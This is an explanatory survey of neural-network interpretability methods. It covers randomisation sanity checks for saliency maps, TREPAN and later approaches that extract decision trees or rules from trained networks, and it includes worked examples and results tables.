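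The experiments used Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing. Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided back-propagation maps did not change, however many layers were random. They did change with shuffled labels, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The guided back-propagation maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

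Part of the first result came from a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided back-propagation maps identical when early layers were random. The main finding still held after the correction, because the maps did not change when the last layer, which determines the network's answer, was random.

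Sixt and colleagues extended the test to the deconvnet and several newer methods that alter the backward pass. On 200 validation images, they measured how similar each method's map for the correct class was to its map for a random class, with identical maps scoring 1. Most of the methods that alter the backward pass, including the deconvnet and guided back-propagation, scored very close to 1. The other methods, including the gradient, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. So gradient maps for different classes have a good deal in common, which fits what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw, but they are not interchangeable.

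For some of the newer methods, Sixt and colleagues proved why the upper layers lose their influence. These methods multiply the backward signal by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer, which pulls all signals towards the same direction. Suppose a layer turns the signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). The signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. After one layer they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.80. The cosine is 0.976 after two layers and 0.997 after three, so the final direction barely depends on which signal started at the top.

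This proof does not cover the deconvnet or guided back-propagation, whose filters keep their negative weights. For those methods, Sixt and colleagues relied on Nie and colleagues' explanation and on measurement. They sent pairs of random signals down from the final layer. For all but two of the altered methods, the two signals ended up almost parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.99. The gradient does not make signals converge in this way.

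They suggest that researchers overlooked the failure because most test photographs contain a single object. If a photograph contains only a dog, a map that highlights the dog looks right whether or not it depends on the class.

### Does failing the test rule a method out?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used the same observation to criticise the randomisation tests. In a picture of a digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps even if the method works properly. They designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. The network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both the gradient and guided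 back-propagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

This is good evidence that guided back-propagation can reveal something a network has learned. It is compatible with the earlier results, because Nie and colleagues had found that guided back-propagation reflects the filtering in the convolutional layers, and a network can learn to ignore baboons in those layers. Comparing a fully trained network with a fully random one does not test whether the maps depend on the last layers or on the chosen class.

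*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a broader theory that covers guided back-propagation and three related methods. All four discard negative terms during the backward pass, which turns the result towards the input. The theory does not require the bell-shaped weight distribution that Nie and colleagues assumed, only that the weights favour no direction. The researchers tested this in VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. The two kinds that favoured no direction reproduced the input about equally well, while the third, which favoured some directions, did significantly worse.

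They also dispute that these methods ignore every change to the upper layers. When they set most of the weights in those layers to zero instead of randomising them, much of the picture disappeared. A random layer still has enough filters aligned with its input to pass the image on, but a layer of mostly zeros does not.

Zheng and colleagues propose reading the pictures as the input information that a network uses, not as scores for how much each pixel matters. But a random network also produces a detailed picture, so the picture alone cannot show that the network's decision depends on what the picture contains. To test this, they feed the picture back into the network. In an experiment with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the network was right about the original photographs more often when it made the same decision from the picture.

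### Failures that remain for plain gradients

Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that a method works, because a program that printed new random noise each time would also produce different maps for different networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradient unaltered respond to random weights. But it also suggests that randomising a network may make its gradients noisier, so some of the change in the maps may be extra noise. Sixt and colleagues also cite a stricter test by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the pixels that a method ranked highest and retrained the network. Guided back-propagation and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over many versions of an image, both did worse than a random ranking.

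Even a plain gradient map can look like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across a uniform area and changes at edges, so the map shows edges whatever the filter has learned.

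Gradients also miss inputs that affect a unit's activation only when they change by a large amount. Suppose a unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for a pixel x. Its activation rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If x is 3, the gradient is 0, although setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the activation from 1 to 0. The deconvnet and guided back-propagation also give 0, so all three methods show the pixel as irrelevant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of such methods, lists this problem, called saturation, as the typical failure of saliency maps. For guided back-propagation, it lists the typical failure as failing the randomisation tests.

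Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering parts of a photograph would detect the saturated pixel, because it makes a large change and measures the result. But according to the same classification, occlusion can give implausible explanations, because a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the network's training images.

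## TREPAN: building a decision tree by querying the network

Saliency maps and deconvnets explain an image network by marking pixels. A network that diagnoses heart disease from a table of test results has no pixels, and a doctor would want to know which combinations of results lead to a diagnosis. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies cases the same way as the network.

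Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats this as a learning problem. It learns to predict the network's answer for each case, even when that answer is wrong, whereas an ordinary tree algorithm learns to predict the true class. Because the network can label any input, TREPAN can obtain as many labelled examples as it needs. Researchers call a network in this role an oracle. The fullest account is Craven's doctoral thesis (1996), *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, in which Craven explains that the name also stands for "Trees parroting networks".

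### Reading the weights or querying the network

Researchers had been extracting rules from networks for some years before TREPAN. The usual classification of their methods comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit from its weights and then combine them. Pedagogical methods, which include TREPAN, treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two.

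Craven illustrates rule extraction with a single unit that has five yes/no inputs, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. The unit's answer is "yes" if

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

Three rules describe it exactly. The answer is "yes" if:

- x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true;
- x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false; or
- x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false.

Checking the second rule gives 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The unknown x₃ can only raise this sum and x₄ has no effect, so the answer is "yes" whatever their values.

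Larger networks make this much harder. With n yes/no features there are 3ⁿ possible rules of this type, since a rule can require each feature to be true or false, or leave it out. For the 15 features in one of Craven and Shavlik's datasets, that is more than 14 million rules. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether the feature raises or lowers the unit's output. This cuts the count to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, but it still doubles with every added feature.

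Working unit by unit has other drawbacks. It assumes that every hidden unit is either on or off, although many use values in between. The number of rules also tends to grow with the number of units, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated. Many of the methods also required a special network design or training procedure, so they did not work on networks already trained in the ordinary way.

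TREPAN avoids these problems because it never uses the network's weights. However, its tree agrees with the network only most of the time, whereas each of the three rules above holds for every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes approximate substitutes for a model, such as TREPAN's trees, from substitutes that must give the same answer as the model on every input.

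### Growing the tree

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run every training example through the network and replace its label with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Choose the leaf where a split could improve the tree's agreement with the network the most.
4. If too few training examples reach that leaf, generate new inputs that would reach it and label them with the network.
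5. Find the best question about a single feature, then try to extend it to a question about several features.
6. Split the leaf in two, and decide whether each new leaf needs further splitting.
7. Repeat from step 3 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 4 deals with a weakness of ordinary tree algorithms, which have less data for each split as the tree grows. The heart disease data cover 303 patients, about 273 of whom are available for training at a time. After four even splits, only about 17 patients would remain at each node, too few to choose a good question. Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN consider at least 1,000 examples before every split, most of them generated.

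TREPAN generates an input by drawing a value for each feature from that feature's marginal distribution, meaning its distribution in the training data regardless of the other features. For a feature with a few possible values, TREPAN counts how often each one occurs. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds the curves. The input must also satisfy the tests on the path from the root to the leaf. If the path requires an age above 50, for example, TREPAN draws only ages above 50.

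### Which leaf to split first

The rule for choosing a leaf in step 3 is to take the one with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated fraction of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated fraction of those on which the tree and the network agree. The product reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)) is therefore the estimated fraction of all inputs that arrive at the node and that the tree classifies differently from the network.

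Suppose half of all inputs reach one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and a tenth reach another, where it agrees 60% of the time. The first leaf scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the second 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, equivalent to 250 and 400 disagreements per 10,000 inputs. TREPAN therefore splits the second leaf first, although fewer inputs reach it.

Craven later tested this rule by comparing TREPAN with a version that grew the tree one whole level at a time. Fidelity was much the same on all six datasets. The rule's main benefit is that a user can stop after any number of splits, instead of being limited to trees with 1, 3, 7 or 15 questions.

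### Questions about several features at once

An ordinary tree asks about one feature per node. TREPAN can use an m-of-n test, which lists n conditions and holds if at least m of them are true. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} holds in any of these cases:

- a is true and b is false;
- a and c are both true; or
- b is false and c is true.

An ordinary tree needs five questions to express this test. If the first is about a, each branch then needs its own question about b and, depending on the answer, another about c.

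These tests suit neural networks because a unit also adds up evidence from several inputs. In Craven's single-unit example, the unit's sum can be positive only if x₁ is true. When it is, the sum is 4k − 7, where k is how many of the conditions "x₂", "x₃" and "not x₅" hold, so at least two of them must hold. The three rules therefore combine into one: x₁ and 2-of-{x₂, x₃, not x₅}.

TREPAN builds such a test step by step, starting with the single-feature question that has the highest gain ratio, the measure that C4.5 uses. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping m the same, which makes the test easier to satisfy, or raising m by one, which makes it harder. At each step, it keeps the change that most improves the gain ratio. For example, it can start from a, add "not b" and raise m to get 2-of-{a, not b}, then add c and keep m at 2 to get 2-of-{a, not b, c}.

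This search can start from the wrong condition, because "is a true?" and "is a false?" separate the examples equally well, but only one of them may lead to the best m-of-n test. In his thesis, Craven therefore kept the two best candidates at each step. He also added a statistical test to reject new conditions that hardly changed how the examples were divided, and replaced gain ratio with information gain, since questions with only two possible answers do not need gain ratio's correction.

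Removing the m-of-n tests lowered fidelity on most of the six datasets when trees with the same number of nodes were compared. The drop was largest for promoters, stretches of DNA that mark where a gene begins to be read. A tree with a single m-of-n test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees whose nodes each tested one feature.

### When to stop

A leaf needs no further splitting if the network gives almost all the inputs that reach it the same answer. TREPAN checks this by generating inputs until it is confident that the proportion p in the most common class is high enough, or until it finds an exception. Formally, it requires

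prob(p < 1 − ε) < δ

and Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. If every input so far has received the same answer, the number needed is z²(1 − ε)/ε, according to a formula in Craven's thesis, where z is about 1.645 for this level of confidence. That gives 52 inputs.

The user can also limit the number of internal nodes, the nodes that hold a question. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 to keep the trees readable, since a tree that matched the network very closely might have to be enormous.

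### Results on four datasets

The four datasets each had two classes. The two DNA tasks were to recognise promoters and to recognise stretches that code for proteins. The Congress task was to predict a member's party from 15 votes. Craven and Shavlik left out a 16th vote to make the task harder.

They measured both accuracy and agreement with the network (fidelity) on test cases that neither the network nor TREPAN had used. For comparison, they also grew trees directly from the training data with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, an algorithm that uses m-of-n tests:

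| Dataset | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Congress votes | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other trees on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. The m-of-n tests alone do not explain this advantage, because ID2-of-3 uses them too. On heart disease, TREPAN's tree, which imitated the network, was about 7 percentage points more accurate than ID2-of-3's, which learned from the patients' true diagnoses.

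A tree can have high fidelity and still repeat fewer than half of the network's mistakes, as the promoter results show. With only two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On promoters they disagreed on 14.3% of test cases, and the network was 3 points more accurate. So only the network was right on about 8.7% of test cases, and only the tree was right on about 5.7%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, so the tree repeated only about 40% of its mistakes. On heart disease, the same calculation gives about 90%. The heart disease tree would therefore be far more useful than the promoter tree for learning where the network goes wrong.

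Craven and Shavlik allowed their networks one hidden layer or none. A network with no hidden units computes a weighted sum for each output, which is easy to approximate with m-of-n tests. The results therefore support the claim that TREPAN works on tables with dozens of columns, but they provide little evidence about networks with many layers.

### How readable the trees were

Craven and Shavlik did not test whether people understood the trees. They used size as a substitute and measured it in two ways, by counting the internal nodes and by counting all the conditions in those nodes. A C4.5 node has only one condition, so the two counts are the same:

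| Dataset | C4.5 nodes | ID2-of-3 nodes | ID2-of-3 conditions | TREPAN nodes | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congress votes | 20.1 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees had the fewest nodes on every problem. They had far fewer conditions than C4.5's trees on protein coding, a similar number on heart disease and votes, and about twice as many on promoters. Craven and Shavlik concluded that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees.

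Some of the trees in Craven's thesis are hard to understand. One tree for recognising protein-coding DNA has only two nodes, but the first tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a three-letter DNA "word". Some of the conditions make biological sense. For example, the first node counts the absence of taa, tag and tga, which mark the end of a protein, as evidence that the DNA codes for one. But few readers could predict the tree's answer for a new sequence without checking the conditions one by one.

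A tree for heart disease is easier to follow. It classifies a patient as healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold, including normal results on an exercise test and no chest pain during exercise. Another condition is high fasting blood sugar, which doctors would normally consider a risk factor. This is easy to spot in the tree, but the tree cannot show whether the network treats high blood sugar as a good sign or whether TREPAN's search added the condition for some other reason.

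### Larger tests and networks built by other people

In his thesis, Craven repeated the experiments with a revised version of TREPAN, using at least 10,000 examples per split and growing trees of up to 31 nodes. He added two datasets, one on which syllables to stress in English words and one on faults in telephone lines. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%.

TREPAN's advantage over ordinary trees was less consistent than before. It was significantly more accurate than both C4.5 and an improved ID2-of-3 on three of the six datasets: heart disease, protein coding and telephone faults. It was no longer significantly better on votes, and it was significantly worse than ID2-of-3 on word stress, with 83.9% accuracy against 85.3%. Craven attributes the word stress result to the size limit, since the ID2-of-3 trees for that dataset had an average of 137 nodes. The promoter trees had also grown to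 an average of 105.5 conditions, compared with 7 for C4.5.

For the telephone data, TREPAN imitated the combined answer of 20 networks, which it could do because it needs only the final answer. Its fidelity was 89.3%.

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained. One controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a lift should stop at the next floor or continue. A four-node tree made the same decision about 90% of the time, even under traffic patterns that were not in the tree's training data. When the two disagreed, the network's scores for stopping and continuing were usually almost equal.

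The other network predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN's tree described only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall, and agreed with it on about 80% of days. The first node accounted for most of this agreement, and adding nodes hardly helped. Even so, trading on the tree's predictions over the 216 test days would have produced gains and losses very similar to the network's. Craven's explanation is that the tree matched the network's predictions of large changes but often disagreed about tiny ones. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, whatever the size of the predicted change.

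### Inputs that never occur

TREPAN's most serious flaw is that it generates inputs by drawing each feature separately, which ignores any relationship between features. Suppose half of all patients are men and 10% of all patients are pregnant women. If TREPAN draws sex and pregnancy independently, 5% of the generated patients will be pregnant men, and only 5% will be pregnant women.

The network will still classify the pregnant men, but its training data contained no such patients, so its answers about them may not be sensible. TREPAN gives these answers the same weight as any others and may use some of its limited nodes to reproduce them. This does not inflate the published fidelity scores, because Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real cases, but it can make the tree worse at matching the network on those cases.

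Craven acknowledged the problem and tried to reduce it by re-estimating the distributions at nodes where the training examples differed significantly from those higher up. After a split on sex, for example, the branch for men would contain no pregnant patients, so TREPAN would stop generating them there. But this helps only after the tree has split on a relevant feature. In his experiments, fidelity was almost identical with and without the new estimates.

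Comparisons with other versions of TREPAN show when generated inputs improve fidelity. A version that drew every possible feature value with equal probability, instead of following the training data, had considerably lower fidelity on heart disease, word stress and telephone faults. Using no generated inputs at all lowered fidelity on heart disease, word stress and promoters, made little difference on protein coding and votes, and raised it considerably on telephone faults. Craven attributed this increase to the many known relationships between features in the telephone-faults dataset, which made the generated inputs misleading.

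The sampling method has a smaller fault even when the features are independent. In one of Craven's examples, an input has to satisfy at least one of two conditions, whose probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. The program picks one condition at random in proportion to these probabilities, makes it true, and then draws the other feature freely. Both conditions therefore hold in (3/5 × 1/3) + (2/5 × 1/2) = 40% of the generated inputs, instead of the correct (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 25%. Drawing inputs freely and discarding those that satisfy neither condition would avoid this error, but could be slow for a leaf that few inputs reach.

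Craven suggested drawing inputs from two better sources. Real cases without known labels are plentiful in fields such as molecular biology, and the neural network can label them. Inputs can also come from a Bayesian network, which models how features depend on each other. The same problem arises in many newer methods, which explain a single prediction by altering the input and fitting a simple model to the results. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tests whether the altered inputs preserve the relationships between features, and assesses this separately from how well the simple model matches the original model.

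### Later variants

TREPAN produces only classification trees, and its m-of-n tests become unwieldy when there are many features. Much of the later work that Li and colleagues survey addressed one of these limits. Dancey and colleagues kept TREPAN's method of generating inputs but grew a tree with single-feature tests. Boz did much the same with C4.5-like trees and added new ways to split continuous features. Krishnan and colleagues instead generated the inputs with a genetic algorithm.

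ANN-DT, by Schmitz and colleagues, chooses splits differently from TREPAN. It measures how much the network's output and each feature vary between pairs of inputs, then splits on the feature whose variation correlates most strongly with the output's. *X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) extended TREPAN to predict numbers as well as classes.

Other researchers used trees in decompositional methods. CRED, by Sato and colleagues, first grows a tree that predicts the network's output from the activations of its hidden units. It then grows more trees that express each condition on a hidden unit in terms of the inputs, and merges the results. Zilke and colleagues extended this to networks with several hidden layers, but Li and colleagues warn that repeated substitution can produce redundant rules that nobody can understand.

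*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) returns to the black-box approach with an algorithm called TREPAC and applies it to gender bias in BERT-based language models. Like TREPAN, TREPAC uses the trained model to label its examples, but it adds a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. If the sample is large enough and the tree makes few enough errors on it, then with high probability the tree will rarely disagree with the model on new inputs. The guarantee applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the sample, so a tree trained on unrealistic inputs could satisfy it and still predict the model's behaviour poorly on real ones.

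## Krishnan et al. (1999): a decision tree from evolved inputs

TREPAN draws an artificial input one feature at a time and only then finds out how the network classifies it. In 1999 Krishnan and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, worked in the opposite order. They chose a class first and then searched for inputs that the network assigns to it. They called these inputs prototypes. Their method has three stages:

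1. A genetic algorithm queries the trained network and finds prototypes.
2. A selection procedure keeps some of the prototypes and discards the rest.
3. A standard algorithm, such as ID3 or C5.0 (the successor to C4.5), grows a decision tree from the prototypes that remain.

Like TREPAN, the method uses only the network's outputs, so it could explain any classifier, as Guidotti and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*.

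### How a genetic algorithm finds a prototype

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random candidates and improves it over many generations. In each generation, a fitness function scores the candidates, and the best ones become parents. Crossover makes a child by taking some values from each parent, and mutation then changes a few of the child's values at random. The children replace the weakest candidates.

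The search needs no gradient, so it can handle features with only a few possible values, such as type of chest pain. It also follows many candidates at once, which makes it less likely to get stuck at the first good solution.

Li and colleagues trace this stage to a method in Eberhart's *The role of genetic algorithms in neural network query-based learning* (1992). Williams and others had used gradients for network inversion, the search for inputs that produce a chosen output. Eberhart used genetic algorithms instead. He suggested using the resulting inputs as extra training examples for a partly trained network, or to help explain a network to its users. Krishnan and colleagues' method is meant for explanation.

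An invented example shows the mechanics. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 10, and its output is sigmoid(x₁ − 3). It answers "yes" if the output is above 0.5, which happens when x₁ is above 3. It ignores x₂. To find prototypes for "yes", let the fitness be the output itself. Four random candidates might be:

- (1, 5), with an output of 0.12;
- (2, 7), with an output of 0.27;
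- (4, 9), with an output of 0.73; and
- (6, 2), with an output of 0.95.

The last two become parents. Crossover takes x₁ from (6, 2) and x₂ from (4, 9), giving (6, 9). A mutation then changes the 6 to an 8, and the output rises to 0.993. A second search uses 1 minus the output as its fitness and finds prototypes for "no".

### Where the split ends up

After more generations, the two searches in this example might leave six prototypes:

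| x₁ | x₂ | Network's output | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 0.993 | yes |
| 9 | 2 | 0.998 | yes |
| 10 | 6 | 0.999 | yes |
| 0 | 4 | 0.05 | no |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | no |
| 1 | 8 | 0.12 | no |

If the tree algorithm places thresholds midway between neighbouring values, as C4.5 does, the best threshold on x₂ gains only 0.19 bits. A threshold on x₁ between 1 and 8 separates the two classes completely and gains the full 1 bit, so the tree has a single split and outputs "yes" if x₁ is above 4.5.

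The tree splits on the right feature, but it splits at 4.5, while the network's boundary is at 3. They disagree on 15% of real inputs if those inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and on half if they are spread evenly from 2 to 5. Yet the tree agrees with the network on all six prototypes, so measuring its fidelity requires real cases.

The size of the error depends only on the prototypes nearest to the boundary. Let the boundary be at b, and let the nearest prototypes on either side be at b − p and b + q. The threshold is then

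b + (q − p)/2

In the example p is 2 and q is 5, so the threshold is 1.5 too high. Adding another hundred prototypes with x₁ = 9 would not move it. But the threshold moves to 3.1 if we add two inputs close to the boundary: (2.8, 5), which the network classifies as "no", and (3.4, 5), which it classifies as "yes". This cuts the disagreement to 1% of evenly spread inputs. However, the two inputs have fitness scores of only 0.55 and 0.60, so a search that rewards confident answers would tend to discard them.

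One remedy is to search for inputs with an output of 0.5, which is possible because inversion works for any chosen output. These inputs would lie on the boundary, and small steps to either side would give the examples most useful to the tree algorithm.

With so few prototypes, the tree may also pick the wrong feature. If the x₂ values of three "yes" and three "no" prototypes are random, there is a 10% chance that some threshold on x₂ also separates the classes perfectly. (Of the 20 ways to arrange three of each in order, two put all of one class first.) The tree algorithm would then score the best splits on x₁ and x₂ equally. In a genetic algorithm the risk is probably higher, because prototypes descended from the same parent often inherit the same x₂, even though it didn't affect their fitness.

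### The published method and its results

How far these problems affected Krishnan and colleagues' trees depends on the fitness function and selection rule they used. Neither Guidotti and colleagues' survey nor Li and colleagues' gives the fitness function. Guidotti and colleagues write that the second stage keeps the best prototypes, whereas Li and colleagues write that it filters out outliers, and cite earlier work on self-organising maps and probabilistic neural networks for this step. A self-organising map represents a dataset by a grid of typical points, while a probabilistic neural network estimates how densely each class's examples surround a given point. Either could identify a prototype that lies far from all the others.

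Removing outliers could prevent unnecessary splits in regions where no real cases occur. But keeping only the best prototypes could make the tree worse if "best" means "classified most confidently", because that would remove the prototypes nearest the decision boundary.

In their abstract, Krishnan and colleagues describe the extracted trees as accurate and comprehensible but give no figures. Guidotti and colleagues say the method produces smaller, more understandable trees from smaller datasets, but they don't give accuracies or tree sizes, or name the test datasets. Smaller trees are plausible, because a few well-separated groups of prototypes need few splits. But a tree can also be small because its training inputs left out the difficult cases.

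Suppose a different network outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 10. Confident prototypes would lie near (10, 10) and (0, 0), and the single question "Is x₁ above 5?" would separate them perfectly. But that one-question tree would disagree with the network on 25% of inputs spread evenly over the square. Adding a second question, whether x₂ is above 2.5 (if x₁ is above 5) or above 7.5 (if it is not), halves the disagreement to 12.5%. Each further halving takes about twice as many steps along the diagonal. Comparing these trees by size alone would therefore favour the smallest, which is the least faithful to the network.

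### Prototypes and optimised images

This search closely resembles activation maximisation, which follows a gradient to the input that excites a unit most. Both methods keep the weights fixed and change the input until the network gives the desired response. With the fitness function in the invented example, they would look for the same input if the chosen unit were the output unit.

However, an optimised image is itself the explanation, which a person has to interpret, while a prototype is a training example for the tree algorithm and nobody needs to look at it. One extreme input may be enough to show what activates a unit most strongly, but a tree has to divide the whole input space, so inputs where the network's output changes are more useful than those that produce the strongest response.

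Both methods can find inputs that produce a confident answer but don't resemble anything real. Nguyen and colleagues showed this for image networks, also using an evolutionary search. A high output alone does not make an input typical of its class, although the word "prototype" suggests that it is. According to Guidotti and colleagues, Krishnan and colleagues used the original dataset to constrain the prototypes, much as later researchers used image priors to keep optimised images natural. The strength of the constraint matters a great deal. Keeping every feature within its observed range, for example, would rule out a patient aged 200 but would still allow impossible combinations of features, such as a patient recorded as both male and pregnant.

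### Inputs between the data points

Another algorithm, *ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999), avoids extreme inputs by generating new inputs through interpolation between the training examples. It then uses the network to compute an output for each new input.

Interpolation would help in the first invented example. Suppose two real cases are (1, 8) and (8, 9), and the program adds four evenly spaced points on the line between them, with x₁ values of 2.4, 3.8, 5.2 and 6.6. The network's output is "no" at 2.4 and "yes" at 3.8, so the threshold falls at 3.1. Whenever two real cases get different outputs, the line between them must cross the boundary, and closely spaced points will show where.

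Interpolated inputs also preserve some relationships between features that TREPAN's sampling ignores. If one feature is always twice another in the real data, it is also twice the other at every interpolated point. Interpolation does not preserve curved relationships. The method suits continuous measurements best, because a point halfway between "pregnant" and "not pregnant" has no meaning.

Schmitz and colleagues had continuous measurements in mind for the output too. Unlike earlier methods, ANN-DT could extract a tree from a network that predicts a number. ANN-DT splits on the feature whose variation between pairs of inputs correlates best with the output's. Li and colleagues give the measure of variation for an output f as

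v_ij(f) = ∫ |∇f(x) · u| dx

where the integral runs along the straight line between points i and j, and u is a step of length 1 in that direction. The measure adds up every rise and fall on the way. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, the difference between the end points is 0 but the variation is 2. A comparison of end points alone would miss the feature responsible.

Once it has chosen a feature, the algorithm sets the threshold so that outputs within each branch vary as little as possible. Schmitz and colleagues found that choosing features by their variation worked significantly better "in certain cases" than the standard method, which also chooses the feature by minimising variance within branches. In three case studies, ANN-DT compared well with CART, a standard tree algorithm that learns directly from the data.

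### Random inputs and pruning for fidelity

Boz (2002), in a paper also titled *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, stayed closer to TREPAN but objected to its m-of-n tests. Boz argued that these tests suit only problems with an m-of-n structure and can produce very complex trees for ordinary problems with many features. His algorithm, DecText, splits on single features, as C4.5 does, and offers four ways to choose the feature for each split.

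DecText's pruning step also depends on artificial inputs. According to Guidotti and colleagues, it generates random inputs, labels them with the network, and works upwards from the bottom of the tree. At each internal node, it tries replacing the whole branch with a leaf that gives the most common label, and keeps the change if the tree's fidelity to the network improves. Suppose 40 random inputs reach a branch, and the branch matches the network's label on 28 of them. If the network labels 30 of the 40 "yes", a single "yes" leaf would match on 30, so DecText would replace the branch with that leaf.

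C4.5 prunes a tree to predict the true classes better, whereas DecText prunes it to match the network. Matching the network is the right aim for an explanation, but it makes the choice of random inputs important. If few of the random inputs resemble a small group of real patients, pruning could remove a branch that handles those patients correctly.

Real and artificial inputs can also be combined. Guidotti and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues used an evolutionary method to improve the trees instead of the inputs. Trees based only on the original training data were the least accurate on test data, and adding examples labelled by the network to that data made the trees significantly more accurate. This supports using the network as an oracle, but also suggests keeping the real cases, which a tree grown only from prototypes would leave out.

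### Oblique splits from hidden units

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes ANN-DT and DecText as suitable for any black box. The method in *A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* (Setiono and Liu, 1999) is less general because it uses the network's hidden units. Setiono and Liu trained a network with one hidden layer and pruned it. They then built a tree from the activations of the remaining hidden units and rewrote the tree's tests in terms of the original inputs.

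The rewriting works because a sigmoid always rises with its input. Suppose a hidden unit computes sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ − 10), and the tree tests whether its activation is above 0.5. This is equivalent to testing whether x₁ + x₂ is above 10. That single test reproduces the diagonal boundary exactly, whereas three single-feature tests still left a disagreement of 12.5%. A split that tests a weighted sum of features is called oblique, because its boundary can run at any angle.

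Setiono and Liu reported that their trees kept the networks' high accuracy and were smaller and more accurate than both ordinary trees and oblique trees built by other methods. But a smaller oblique tree is not always easier to read. A hidden unit with 13 inputs would produce a question with 13 weights, and few readers could tell at a glance which patients satisfy it. Pruning the network first helps because every connection it removes shortens a question.

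Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, returned to treating the network as a black box. Each split in their trees tests one feature, but each leaf contains a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability for each class. A single leaf with no splits would be enough for the diagonal network. They used TREPAN's sampling method to generate inputs. On 12 standard datasets, their trees had higher accuracy and fidelity than trees from C4.5 and from ExTree, an extraction algorithm with ordinary leaves.

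### Searching through sorted weights

Krishnan and colleagues also published *A search technique for rule extraction from trained neural networks* in 1999, which describes a method that works directly from the weights. It searches for the combinations of yes/no inputs that make a unit active, and sorts the weights by size so that it can skip many combinations.

For example, suppose a unit is active when its weighted sum is above 6, and its inputs a, b, c and d have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1. All the weights are positive, so once a combination activates the unit, any further inputs can only raise the sum. There are 15 combinations of one or more inputs, but a search can settle them all with six sums:

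- **One input:** a gives 5, which is too low. The other weights are smaller, so no single input is enough.
- **Two inputs:** a and b give 8, and a and c give 7, so both pairs activate the unit. The pair a and d gives exactly 6, which is not above 6. The pair b and c gives 5, which rules out the two remaining pairs because their sums are lower still.
- **Three or four inputs:** b, c and d give 6, which is again too low. Every other combination of this size contains one of the successful pairs.

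The unit is therefore active exactly when a is true and at least one of b and c is true.
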